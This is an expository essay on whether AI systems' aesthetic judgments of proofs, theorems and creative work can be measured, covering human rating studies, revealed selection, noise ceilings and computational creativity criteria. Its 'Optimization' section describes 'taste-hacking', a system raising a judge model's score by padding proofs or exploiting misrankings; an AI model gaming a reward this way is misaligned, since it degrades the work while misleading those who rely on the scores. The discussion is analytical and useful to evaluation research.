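# Can aesthetic judgment in mathematics, science and game design be measured in AI systems?

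## What would it mean to measure an aesthetic judgment?

An aesthetic judgment is a judgment that something is elegant, beautiful, interesting or fun, as distinct from correct or useful. Mathematicians judge proofs and the questions they choose to work on this way, scientists judge research ideas, and game designers judge rules and levels. Someone who makes these judgments well, and chooses by them, has taste. AI systems now make them too, sometimes because a user wants an opinion and sometimes because a program has generated thousands of conjectures and most must be discarded. Measuring these judgments means assigning numbers to them and checking those numbers against something outside the system that made the judgments.

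Mathematics now has a practical need to measure aesthetic judgment, because proofs have become easy to produce. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge used the company's model Claude to make the proof, which is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct, and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Their certification has no bearing on whether the proof is elegant.

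The volume of new results matters as much as their fame. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe an October release in which OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had set its model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nobody reads that fast, and Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, concludes that when results are easy to generate, "selection becomes the bottleneck".

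People disagree about who should do the selecting. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect that even if AI outdoes mathematicians at research, society will need them to formulate and prioritize questions, though they allow that AI may eventually be better at this too. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

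In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the understanding that solving problems once signaled. The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replied that what counts as understanding has changed before and will change again.

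A proxy, to use the medalists' word, is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about. Solving a hard problem was a good proxy for insight as long as nobody could do it without insight. Every attempt to measure elegance or interestingness also relies on proxies, and these can also become unreliable if a system learns to score well on them without the quality they stand for.

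### Experiences, verdicts and works

If you cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, 62 squares remain. Thirty-one dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, cannot cover them exactly, and there are at least two ways to prove this. A computer can try every arrangement and find that each one fails. Or one can notice that opposite corners have the same color, so the cut leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

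Both proofs are correct. Someone meeting the coloring argument for the first time may feel a small jolt of pleasure, which is an aesthetic experience. Saying that it is the more elegant proof is an aesthetic verdict, and a teacher who has presented it thirty times can give that verdict without feeling the pleasure. Coming up with the argument is a separate accomplishment, and many people who would never have found it can still judge it.

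Researchers can measure an AI system's aesthetic verdicts by comparing them with a standard, and they can measure whether others rate the system's own work highly. These two abilities need separate experiments. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds in *A Matter of Interest*. They had language models rate the interestingness of competition problems. They also took problems that models had composed, removed the invalid ones by hand, and had 30 people rate the rest. Ratings and rankings cannot show whether a system has aesthetic experiences, since it could print the same verdict with or without them.

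Elegance, beauty, interestingness and fun are also different judgments. Elegance is mostly economy of means, and the coloring proof is elegant because it needs only one observation. Beauty is broader and vaguer. A long proof can be beautiful without being economical, and mathematicians do not all describe beauty in the same way. Interestingness is how much a problem, theorem or idea seems worth attention, whether or not it is beautiful. The domino puzzle is minor even though its solution is neat, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be extremely interesting even if it were ugly. Beauty and interestingness do affect each other, though. The coloring argument rules out every board with unequal numbers of light and dark squares, while the computer search covers only one board, and that generality makes the argument more interesting as well as shorter. Fun comes from doing an activity,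 such as trying to cover a real board with dominoes, which is fun for ten minutes but stops being fun once you read the answer.

A single "quality" score blends all of these. Leech and colleagues kept a few of the verdicts separate when they graded OpenAI's results. One paper claims to prove that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented if true, quoted a reader who saw "nothing much" in its originality, and judged that it had no practical value. Averaging those three grades would wrongly suggest that the paper is middling.

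### Three standards of comparison

An AI system's aesthetic judgment usually comes from a judge model, a language model asked to rate or compare pieces of work. Researchers have compared these judgments with human ratings, the choices people actually made, and later outcomes.

Human ratings are the most direct standard, because the experimenter can ask people about exactly the quality in question. Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people online, had them think about each problem for at least a minute, and asked them to score its interestingness and difficulty from 0 to 100. They then compared each problem's average human score with its average score from each model. Such comparisons usually use the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts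 for, so a correlation of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.64. The weakness of ratings is that people give them on request, with limited time to think. A minute is enough to form a reasonable opinion of a contest problem, but a research paper takes much longer to judge, and experts who can spend a day on one are expensive.

Revealed selection is the record of what people have singled out by naming, listing, citing or awarding it, so researchers don't have to ask anyone for a judgment. Gangloff took theorems from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and recorded which ones contributors had marked as the main results of a file, which appeared on curated lists, and which had a name. Correlation is awkward when a theorem is either marked or not, so Gangloff reports AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen selected item above a randomly chosen unselected one. An AUROC of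 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two theorems out of five are marked, there are six ways to pair a marked theorem with an unmarked one, and a score that ranks the marked theorem higher in five of those pairs has an AUROC of 5/6, about 0.83. On Mathlib's main results, a weighted combination of computable features, such as the length of the statement and the depth of the proof, reached 0.78.

People made these selections in large numbers, for their own reasons and with no experimenter watching, but the record doesn't include those reasons. Curators may list a theorem because students need it, for example. The three kinds of selection in Mathlib also overlap little. Of the theorems that carry at least one of any two marks, only 3% to 10% carry both. Zibrowius (2026) argues in *Disgusted by AI?* that mathematicians talk about beauty but have always valued the first proof of an unproved theorem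 most, not a beautiful exposition of a known one. If so, prizes and jobs are evidence about priority far more than about taste. The selections must also be made by humans for the standard to mean anything. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's release settled 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list that AI systems had ranked, and a judge model that agreed with such a list would only be agreeing with other models.

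Later outcomes, such as citations, are selections too, but they come after the verdict, so scoring a verdict against them treats it as a forecast. Gangloff collected sentences in which later papers cite a particular numbered result of an earlier paper, and tested whether the cited results could be identified in advance. A judge model reached an AUROC of 0.591, where 0.5 is chance. The authors' own choices, measured by whether they stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma, gave only 0.625. Since even those choices predicted citations only a little better than chance, a low score on this standard is weak evidence against a judge. Citations also depend on usefulness, so a dull lemma that many papers need will be cited more than a beautiful theorem that later work rarely uses.

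### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Whatever the standard, a measure of aesthetic judgment must be reliable, giving about the same result when repeated. It must also be valid, tracking the quality it is meant to track, and it must remain valid when a system is optimized to score well on it.

A model's reliability is easy to check because one can ask it the same question many times. Mishra and colleagues collected 20 responses from most of their models. For people, the standard method is to randomly split a panel of raters in half, average the ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages.

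Suppose the two half-panels' averages correlate at 0.6. Shared opinion then accounts for 0.6 of the variance in each half's averages (the spread of scores from item to item), and noise accounts for the other 0.4. Merging the halves leaves the shared part at 0.6 and cuts the noise in half, to 0.2, so the shared part of the whole panel's average is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate this directly. If two halves correlate at r, the reliability of the whole is 2r / (1 + r), which here is 2(0.6) / 1.6 = 0.75.

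Even a predictor that reproduces the shared opinion exactly cannot predict the noise. Its correlation with the panel's average is the square root of the reliability, √0.75 ≈ 0.87, and no predictor can be expected to do better. This limit, which depends on how much people disagree among themselves, is called the noise ceiling. In terms of R², the ceiling is the reliability itself, 0.75. A model that correlates at 0.80 with this panel is therefore close to the ceiling, though its score would look mediocre compared with a perfect 1.

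It is easy to set the noise ceiling too low by using the agreement between two half-panels without correcting for panel size. Mishra and colleagues report R² values between models and people from about 0.48 to 0.78, and give as their noise ceiling a split-half R² of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87), which is lower than the best model's score. If 0.72 is the uncorrected agreement between two half-panels, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.92 for the whole panel. The ceiling would then be an R² of about 0.92, and the best model would be some way below it. The study used 18 problems and the confidence interval is wide, so both estimates of the ceiling are uncertain.

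The calculation also treats all disagreement between raters as noise, including honest differences of taste. If every rater overrates famous theorems, it counts the shared error as shared opinion, and the ceiling comes out too high. Gangloff has evidence that some differences of taste are real. Gangloff split each author's papers into two halves and used each half to estimate how far the properties of the results the author chose to put in introductions departed from the common pattern. The two estimates agreed four to six times more than estimates from random sets of papers in the same field. These personal departures are small compared with what mathematicians share, but they are stable, and a predictor given the rater's identity could use them.

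### Validity

A judge model that always gives the same item the same score is perfectly reliable, but it may be measuring the wrong thing, such as difficulty. When Mishra and colleagues compared each participant's interestingness ratings with their difficulty ratings, the average R² was 0.47. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it was 0.9 or higher. Noise may explain some of that gap, since one person's ratings of ten problems are imprecise, which lowers correlations. Still, a model could agree with people about contest problems largely by rating how hard they are, and it would then disagree with them about a problem that is hard and tedious.

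Fame could also explain a high score, since the judge model's training data may have included the theorem's paper or a hundred later papers praising it. Gangloff tested for memory of the papers by having the judge rate results from 1,418 papers posted after the model's release. The judge picked out the results that authors had put in their introductions slightly better than it had in older papers, so it cannot be relying on memory of the papers. In practice, establishing validity consists mostly of checks like this, in which someone names a rival explanation for the agreement and then looks for cases where that explanation would predict something different.

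### Optimization

Engineers can also use a model's scores to train another model, rather than only read them. The model that provides the scores is then called a reward model, and it is often trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. The same network can serve as a judge model or a reward model, but when it is a reward model, the system in training adjusts its output toward whatever raises the score. Raising a judge's aesthetic score without making the work better is taste-hacking, a form of reward hacking.

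One proxy for interestingness is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. Gangloff found that this ratio alone picks out Mathlib's main results with an AUROC of 0.685, presumably because important theorems often have short statements and long proofs. But the people who wrote Mathlib were not trying to raise the ratio. A system rewarded for raising it could do so by padding its proofs, which would make the mathematics worse.

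Judge models are harder to game than a ratio, but another of Gangloff's experiments gives some reason for worry. A language model wrote dull variants (special cases, weakened versions and needless generalizations) of 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for guessing, so it was still wrong more often than right. These errors matter because a system in training produces thousands of close variants of its own work and will keep whichever one the judge ranks highest.

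## What do mathematicians call beautiful, and do they agree?

Comparing an AI system's judgments of mathematical beauty with mathematicians' own makes sense only if mathematicians mean something fairly definite by "beautiful" and apply the word to roughly the same things. They have written about what they mean by it for more than a century, mostly from introspection. The data on whether they agree are much newer and at first seem contradictory.

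### Accounts of mathematical beauty

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy gave the best-known account of mathematical beauty in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He wanted the best mathematics to be serious as well as beautiful. A theorem is serious if the ideas it connects are naturally linked to many others, whether or not it has any practical use. Hardy considered chess problems genuine mathematics but not serious, because nothing outside chess depends on them. He was less sure how to define beauty, but offered three qualities that good proofs share: unexpectedness (the argument takes a surprising form), inevitability (the conclusion is inescapable) and economy (a single line of attack is enough). He thought that going through a list of cases was one of the duller ways to prove anything.

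Henri Poincaré, a generation earlier, was more concerned with how a sense of beauty helps people make discoveries. Paterson (2013), in *The Aesthetics of Mathematical Proofs*, contrasts this interest in how people do mathematics with Hardy's wish to show that it is worth doing. Poincaré thought that the mind keeps combining ideas unconsciously after a mathematician puts a problem down, and that nearly all of the combinations are useless. In his account, an aesthetic feeling that "all true mathematicians recognize" brings the few harmonious ones to attention, and these tend to be fruitful too. Because this selection happens before anyone has a proof, an idea that seems beautiful can still be wrong. Poincaré admitted this, and noticed that the false inspirations would usually have been elegant if true.

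Gian-Carlo Rota, a twentieth-century mathematician and philosopher, thought that people call mathematics "beautiful" when they mean "enlightening". Understanding a piece of mathematics usually takes long and messy work, but people remember it afterwards as a flash of insight, which Rota called the light-bulb mistake. He thought mathematicians prefer to talk of beauty because they dislike concepts that come in degrees, and he saw enlightenment as a matter of degree but beauty as all or nothing. He also denied that surprise is enough to make a result beautiful. Everyone was surprised when topologists found that some high-dimensional spheres can be smooth in several incompatible ways, but Rota wrote that nobody had called the fact beautiful, "then or now". The mathematician Michael Monastyrsky has since called John Milnor's construction of such spheres beautiful.

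Paul Erdős liked to talk about a Book that contains the best proof of every theorem, but he offered no definition of beauty. He said that a mathematician need not believe in God but should believe in the Book. The idea of the Book assumes that the best proof is the same for everybody, a view that philosophers call aesthetic realism. Aigner and Ziegler later published a collection of candidates for the Book, *Proofs from THE BOOK*, which experimenters have used as a source of supposedly beautiful proofs.

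Tao, in *What is good mathematics?* (2007), lists 21 qualities that can make a piece of mathematics good. Beauty and elegance are separate entries, as are rigor, depth, usefulness and clear exposition. His example of beauty is the identities of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and his example of elegance is a Book proof, which reaches a difficult result with minimal effort. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) interprets the list as requiring only one of these qualities, whereas Hardy wanted several together. Tao sees no obvious way to combine the 21 into one ranking, but suggests that the best work is also part of a longer story and leads to more good mathematics of other kinds. Endre Szemerédi's proof that every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of any length was intricate and hard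 to follow, but a lemma from it has had a huge number of uses elsewhere, which no reader could have foreseen from the proof alone.

### Hardy and Rota on two short proofs

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes begins by supposing that some finite list contains them all. Multiplying the primes on the list together and adding 1 gives a new number. Dividing this number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list is missing a prime. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, the new number is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list.

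Hardy also gives examples of theorems that are not serious. One is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089), leaving aside palindromes and numbers that end in zero. Testing every four-digit number is enough to prove this.

Euclid's proof does well on all of Hardy's criteria. The primes are the building blocks of arithmetic, multiplying the whole list together is an odd thing to try, and after that one step the conclusion is unavoidable. The case check's conclusion is just as unavoidable, but the check has no surprises, takes thousands of steps, and establishes a fact that connects with almost nothing else. Rota judges a proof by what the reader understands afterwards. Someone who has followed Euclid's proof can see why no list of primes could be complete, and could show that any list a skeptic proposed was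 missing one. After following the case check, the reader knows which two numbers passed but not why.

Hardy's and Rota's criteria agree here, but they disagree on other proofs. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime one more than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. It is surprising and extremely economical, but a reader can verify it without learning where its formulas came from, so it meets Hardy's criteria much better than Rota's. The reverse would be true of a long proof that makes everything clear but surprises nobody. An experimenter who uses only pairs like Euclid's proof and the case check therefore can't tell which quality the raters are responding to.

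### Surveys of theorems and proofs

In 1988 David Wells, a writer on mathematics, invited readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. *Are these the most beautiful?* (Wells, 1990) reports the results from 68 replies. Wells excluded eight others, including one from a reader who gave every theorem zero because they saw mathematics as a tool and thought beauty belonged to art. Euler's identity, e^(iπ) = −1, came first with an average of 7.7, and the infinity of the primes scored 7.5. One of Ramanujan's identities tied for last at 3.9, although one reader ranked it first and wrote "12" in the margin. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood had singled it out for its supreme beauty, and it is the kind of result that Tao gives as an example of beauty.

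The readers also disagreed about simplicity. One took points off the theorem about sums of two squares because it had no simple proof, but Wells thought the lack of a simple proof was a sign of depth and a reason to add points. Another marked Euler's identity down for being too simple. Wells concluded that the idea that mathematicians largely agree about beauty is "at best grossly oversimplified".

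Wells's point is fair about individuals, but the averages show more agreement than he allowed. Suppose readers' scores for a theorem typically fell about 3 points from its average. If the 68 readers had no preferences in common, chance would produce a gap of roughly 1.5 points between the highest and lowest of the 24 averages. The actual gap was 3.8 points, so the readers must have shared some preferences, even though their individual scores varied widely. Fame may explain part of this agreement, as Wells suspected, since many people have heard that Euler's identity is beautiful.

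Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, avoided famous examples by asking 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Each participant rated how accurately 80 adjectives described that proof. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together and represents each group by one dimension, or factor. They set aside one of the five factors because it mostly contained words, such as "crude" and "careless", that few participants thought accurate. The other four were aesthetics ("striking", "ingenious", "beautiful"), intricacy ("dense", "difficult" and, at the opposite end, "simple"), utility and precision. These four are nearly independent, so knowing how intricate a proof is does little to predict whether people will find it beautiful.

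"Beautiful" and "simple" had a correlation of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. This surprised the researchers, because many mathematicians have said that the two go together. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so people asked for a beautiful proof think of a simple one and conclude that the two are connected. If so, mathematicians would be wrong about the connection, but their judgments of which proofs are beautiful would still be sound. But the result is weaker evidence than it looks against Hardy's view that beautiful proofs are economical. Participants used "simple" as the opposite of "dense" and "difficult", so they probably meant easy to follow, and a proof with only one idea can be very hard to follow. "Efficient" is closer to what Hardy had in mind, and its correlation with "beautiful" was 0.33.

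These data fit Rota's account better, though not on every point. "Enlightening" correlated with "beautiful" at 0.57, but "elegant" reached 0.75 and "pleasing" 0.68, so enlightenment is at most part of what people mean by beauty. When participants rated how well "beautiful" fitted their proof, 73% chose one of the three middle answers, so most were willing to treat beauty as a matter of degree.

This survey could not test whether mathematicians agree, because each participant had a different proof in mind. In 2016 Inglis and Aberdein gave 112 mathematicians the same proof, taken from Aigner and Ziegler's collection. It proves Sylvester's theorem, that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. About 60% rated this Book proof below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale, and only 32% rated it above. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*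 (2020), they repeated the exercise with 203 mathematicians and told half of them where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof higher than those who did not, so reputation can evidently raise a score. Applied mathematicians, who are probably less familiar with Erdős's Book, showed no such effect.

### Brain imaging

If Rota is right, the reaction that people report may not be aesthetic. Zeki, Romaya, Benincasa and Atiyah (2014) looked for evidence in the brain by asking 15 mathematicians to rate 60 equations from −5 (ugly) to +5 (beautiful) and, two or three weeks later, to judge each one ugly, neutral or beautiful in a brain scanner. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that is also active when people enjoy art and music, was more active when they judged an equation beautiful. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how well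 each person said they understood each equation, which is some evidence against the view that "beauty" is just another word for understanding. However, the same region responds to other kinds of reward, so the scans are better evidence of pleasure than of a specifically aesthetic response.

The Aperiodical (2014) found in the published data that 13 of the 15 mathematicians rated Euler's identity beautiful in the scanner and the other two rated it neutral. Over all 60 equations, though, the mathematicians' ratings before and during the scan correlated at only 0.61 (R² = 0.37), partly because the scanner ratings allowed only three choices. Still, mathematicians whose own ratings are this inconsistent cannot be expected to agree closely with one another.

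### Scores and rankings

Suppose one mathematician scores three proofs 9, 8 and 7, and another scores them 5, 4 and 3. They might disagree about whether the third proof is beautiful, but they rank the proofs in the same order, so the second mathematician may simply be a harsher marker. If they had rated only the first proof, their 9 and 5 would look like a disagreement about beauty, and nobody could tell from the data whether they just used the scale differently. The experiments on Sylvester's theorem have this weakness.

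A shared ranking is enough to give researchers a stable target, because they can test whether a judge prefers the same proof in each pair as mathematicians do. If mathematicians don't share a ranking, their average scores won't reflect anyone's taste, and a new panel would not reproduce them. However, a ranking doesn't show whether any of the proofs is beautiful, since mathematicians may find even the top one dull.

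Sa, Alcock, Inglis and Tanswell collected rankings directly. They showed people two equations at a time and asked which was more beautiful. Twenty-four British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates in mathematics each made 20 choices among 20 of the equations from the brain-imaging study. The researchers converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each equation a strength β and sets the probability that equation i beats equation j at

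e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

Two equations of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a direct comparison, and a lead of 1.1 raises the stronger one's chance to about 75%. For the British mathematicians, Euler's identity had the highest strength, 2.39, and the second Bianchi identity, a formula about curvature, had the lowest, −1.46. Under the model, Euler's identity therefore has about a 98% chance of beating the second Bianchi identity.

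When the researchers split each country's mathematicians into random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.72 on average in both Britain and China. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two full-size panels from the same country would correlate at about 0.84. The British and Chinese panels correlated at 0.85, so they agreed about as well as two panels from the same country would. The physicist Paul Dirac claimed that mathematical beauty is the same in all countries, and that seems to be right for these 20 equations and two countries. The undergraduates' scores correlated with the British mathematicians' at 0.78, though Hardy thought that fully appreciating good mathematics took a great deal of training.

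Proofs gave a similar result. Thirty-one British mathematicians compared eight proofs, two at a time, and the split-half correlation was 0.64. They ranked Euclid's proof first. So mathematicians could agree a good deal about which proofs are better and still give the Book proof of Sylvester's theorem low scores.

The basis for their agreement is less certain. Among the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's score by nearly a quarter of the whole range, so they may partly have been judging how the equations looked on the page. Sa and colleagues also did not ask which equations people already knew, so shared exposure to famous mathematics could have produced the same ranking in Britain and China without any shared sense of beauty.

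In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) avoided the influence of fame by asking people to compare mathematical arguments to landscape paintings. Hardly anyone would have heard such comparisons before. They had 300 laypeople, recruited online, read four short arguments, such as Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, and rate how similar each was to each of four paintings. After the researchers removed people who failed comprehension questions, the 16 average ratings had a reliability of 0.93. With clips of piano music instead of paintings, reliability was 0.72. Scientific American's *Comparing Beauty in Math and Art* quotes Inglis, who had expected such judgments to be unstable, calling the results "quite counterintuitive, albeit very persuasive".

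Individuals, however, barely agreed. The median correlation between one person's ranking and everyone else's was 0.22 for paintings and 0.09 for music. This is consistent with the high reliability of the averages, since a reliability of 0.93 from about 230 people implies that any two of them correlate at only about 0.05 on average. A panel's ranking can be highly reproducible and still be nearly useless for predicting another person's ranking. Mathematicians comparing proofs may well agree more than laypeople matching arguments to paintings, but Sa and colleagues' participants each made only 20 of the 190 possible comparisons between equations, too few to show how far any individual differed from the panel.

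Matching an argument to a painting need not be an aesthetic judgment either. In a pilot, some people paired a painting of bears with an argument that mentioned a group of friends. Johnson and Steinerberger replaced that painting and had another 300 people rate the arguments and paintings separately on ten adjectives derived mainly from Hardy. Elegance, profundity and clarity were the best predictors of beauty for both, and similarities calculated from those three ratings correlated at 0.44 with the first group's matches. This modestly supports the view that the matches were partly aesthetic.

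### Whether background explains the disagreement

Someone who believes in a common standard can reply that mathematicians disagree because they have different knowledge and needs. Paterson notes that Rota considered beauty objective but dependent on context, so a community could agree at any given time and still change its mind later. Tao explains that fields could come to differ because a new field may need conjectures and experiments while a mature one needs general theory, and because each field attracts people who already like its style. McAllister (2005) similarly argues in *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof* that theoretical physicists' ideas of mathematical beauty depend on the branches of mathematics they use.

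Some of the disagreement in Wells's survey seems to come from differences in what readers prefer and what they know. One reader noticed that they preferred theorems in algebra and number theory to those in geometry and analysis. Wells also cites François Le Lionnais, who thought that Euler's identity had been astonishing in its day but now seemed merely natural because the reason for it had become so obvious. Readers who find the identity obvious and those who find it astonishing could both be responding correctly to what they know.

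If the reply is right, people with similar training should agree more with one another, and there is some evidence that they do. Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues had 20 mathematics undergraduates and 20 other undergraduates sort 64 equations into nine piles by beauty, and the mathematics students agreed with one another more than the other students did. In Johnson and Steinerberger's music experiment, the rankings of laypeople who had taken higher mathematics correlated at 0.60 with those of Yale students in mathematics courses. For laypeople who had not, the correlation was 0.13.

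But background can't explain all of the disagreement. One of Wells's readers considered giving a theorem 10, then decided it wasn't so exciting and gave it 2, and said that mood affected several other scores. The mathematicians in the brain-imaging study changed many of their ratings within about three weeks, though they still worked in the same fields. If mood counts as part of the context, no disagreement could be evidence against a common standard. A better test would have specialists from several fields rank the same unfamiliar proofs twice, some weeks apart. If background is the main cause, they should mostly repeat their own rankings and agree much more with specialists in their own field than with those in other fields.

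## How have researchers evaluated the creativity of machines?

Long before language models, researchers built programs that wrote poems, composed melodies and proposed theorems, and asked people what they thought of the results. Their field, computational creativity, studies behavior that people would call creative in a human and tries to reproduce it on computers. Nearly all of its evaluation methods depend on human ratings at some stage, so they are subject to the kind of disagreement that Wells found among mathematicians.

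In *Creativity in a nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden gives the standard definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artifacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". Aesthetic judgment is part of judging value, because beauty is one kind of value. But beauty is not enough to make something creative, since a program that prints Euclid's proof has produced something beautiful that is not new.

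Boden calls it H-creativity when an idea is new to history and P-creativity when it is new only to whoever had it. A student who finds Euclid's proof unaided, for example, is P-creative. In *Computer models of creativity*, Boden argues that P-creativity is what researchers need to explain, much as anyone who wants to understand Wimbledon champions should start with how ordinary people play tennis. P-creativity is harder to establish in a language model than in a student, because the model's training text may already contain the idea.

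### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposed 18 criteria for judging a program by its output. People rate each output from 0 to 1 for typicality (how far it is an example of the intended kind, such as a joke) and for value (how good an example it is). Typicality mattered because joke generators of the time often produced sentences nobody would recognize as jokes. The evaluator also chooses cut-offs for "typical" and "highly valued", and lists the known examples that guided the program's design, called the inspiring set. The evaluation produces a set of averages and ratios.

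Ritchie counts an output as novel if it is untypical of its kind or missing from the inspiring set. He does not have people rate novelty because he worried that they would compare each output with everything they had ever seen, which would test for H-creativity.

Suppose a program writes 100 melodies. Raters find 40 of them untypical, and they value 10 of those 40 highly, along with 20 of the typical melodies. Ritchie's criterion 6 divides the number of good untypical melodies by the total output, which gives 10/100 = 0.10. Criterion 7 divides it by the number of untypical melodies, which gives 10/40 = 0.25. Criterion 8a divides it by the number of good melodies, which gives 10/30, or about 0.33.

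A program could improve these numbers by discarding good work. If it deleted its 20 good typical melodies, 80 would remain, criterion 6 would rise to 10/80 = 0.125, and criterion 8a would rise to 1. The loss would show up in criteria that also count typical work, such as the overall share of good melodies, which would fall from 0.30 to 0.125. Ritchie intended evaluators to choose among the criteria, but an evaluator who chose only those about untypical work would miss the loss.

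The results also depend heavily on the chosen cut-offs and weights. Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse, after volunteers had rated 168 of its attempts at a stanza. With every cut-off at 0.7, 12% of the untypical stanzas counted as good. For the same stanzas and ratings, lowering only the cut-off for value to 0.3 raised this to 45%, and setting all the cut-offs to 0.5 reduced it to zero. Typicality combined a score for grammar with the number of lines. Changing the weights of those two parts, again for the same stanzas and ratings, moved the ratio of good untypical stanzas to good typical ones between 0.05 and 0.52.

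Evaluators can also change what the ratings mean. Francisco Pereira and colleagues tested Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird". They calculated each blend's value from how well it met the goal that Divago was already using to guide its search, and nobody rated the results. In one set of tests, on imaginary creatures, the average value was a perfect 1.0. This shows that the search worked, but not that anybody would value the creatures. Ritchie objected that such studies kept the formulas while changing what they measured.

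Ritchie recognized that typicality is less useful in mathematics, because a program can easily guarantee that everything it produces is a well-formed conjecture. For language models, the inspiring set is arguably all of the training data, which is too large to list. The criteria also count an output as a copy only if it matches a known example exactly, so a poem with one word changed would pass as new. Ritchie suggested counting near matches too, but that requires a way to measure how similar two works are.

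### Product or process

Ritchie judged a program's creativity by its output and deliberately ignored how the program worked. He argued that people usually judge artists by their works because they cannot see the mental process behind them. He also wanted to leave open which kinds of computation lead to creative results, because a definition of creativity that already favors one kind cannot be used to test whether that kind works best.

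In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) argues that people who assess art should also know how it was made. He imagines two paintings of apparently random dots. The first artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, with its color showing the artist's feelings and its position showing how close they are. The second artist says the dots are random. A visitor returns a week later to buy the first painting, cannot tell which one it is, and leaves with neither. Colton thinks it is reasonable to prefer the first painting even though nothing on the canvas distinguishes it.

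The story is more convincing about art than about mathematics, because a reader can see why the coloring argument about dominoes is elegant without knowing who thought of it. But process matters a great deal in judging whether a system has taste. If a program generates a thousand proofs and a person publishes the best one, that proof is evidence of the person's taste but only weak evidence of the program's.

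Colton's own test, the creative tripod, takes this into account. An evaluator describes how a program works and decides whether its behavior shows skill, appreciation and imagination. A program that lacks any of these is not creative. AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen, draws skillfully and invents scenes, but Cohen had to decide each morning which pictures to keep, so Colton denied that it was creative. NEvAr, a program that evolves abstract images, can use a formula to score its own work, and Colton was willing to call it creative for that reason.

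This test of appreciation is easy to pass because it does not require anyone to agree with the scores. A formula that preferred the ugliest images would also seem to pass. *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) adds that Colton does not say who should decide whether a program has the three qualities. Colton judged his own programs, including HR, which forms mathematical concepts and conjectures.

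### FACE and IDEA

Colton, Charnley and Pease later proposed a pair of more detailed models in *Computational Creativity Theory*. In one of them, FACE, an evaluator lists what a program has invented. The letters stand for framing information (text that explains the work), an aesthetic measure, a concept, and an expression of a concept. A program can also invent a method for producing any of these, which makes eight kinds of invention. A program that invents a scene and paints it performs the creative act ⟨C, E⟩. If it also invents the standard for judging the painting, the act is ⟨A, C, E⟩, which counts as more creative. A program that applies a standard supplied by its user gets no credit for the aesthetic measure.

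Whether a system invents a standard or applies someone else's matters for any claim that it has taste of its own. However, this way of counting doesn't measure how good the inventions are. One version of The Painting Fool, Colton's painting program, made collages from news articles. Colton and colleagues credit it with generating the aesthetic measure that a collage should illustrate its article's theme, although it never applied that measure to its collages.

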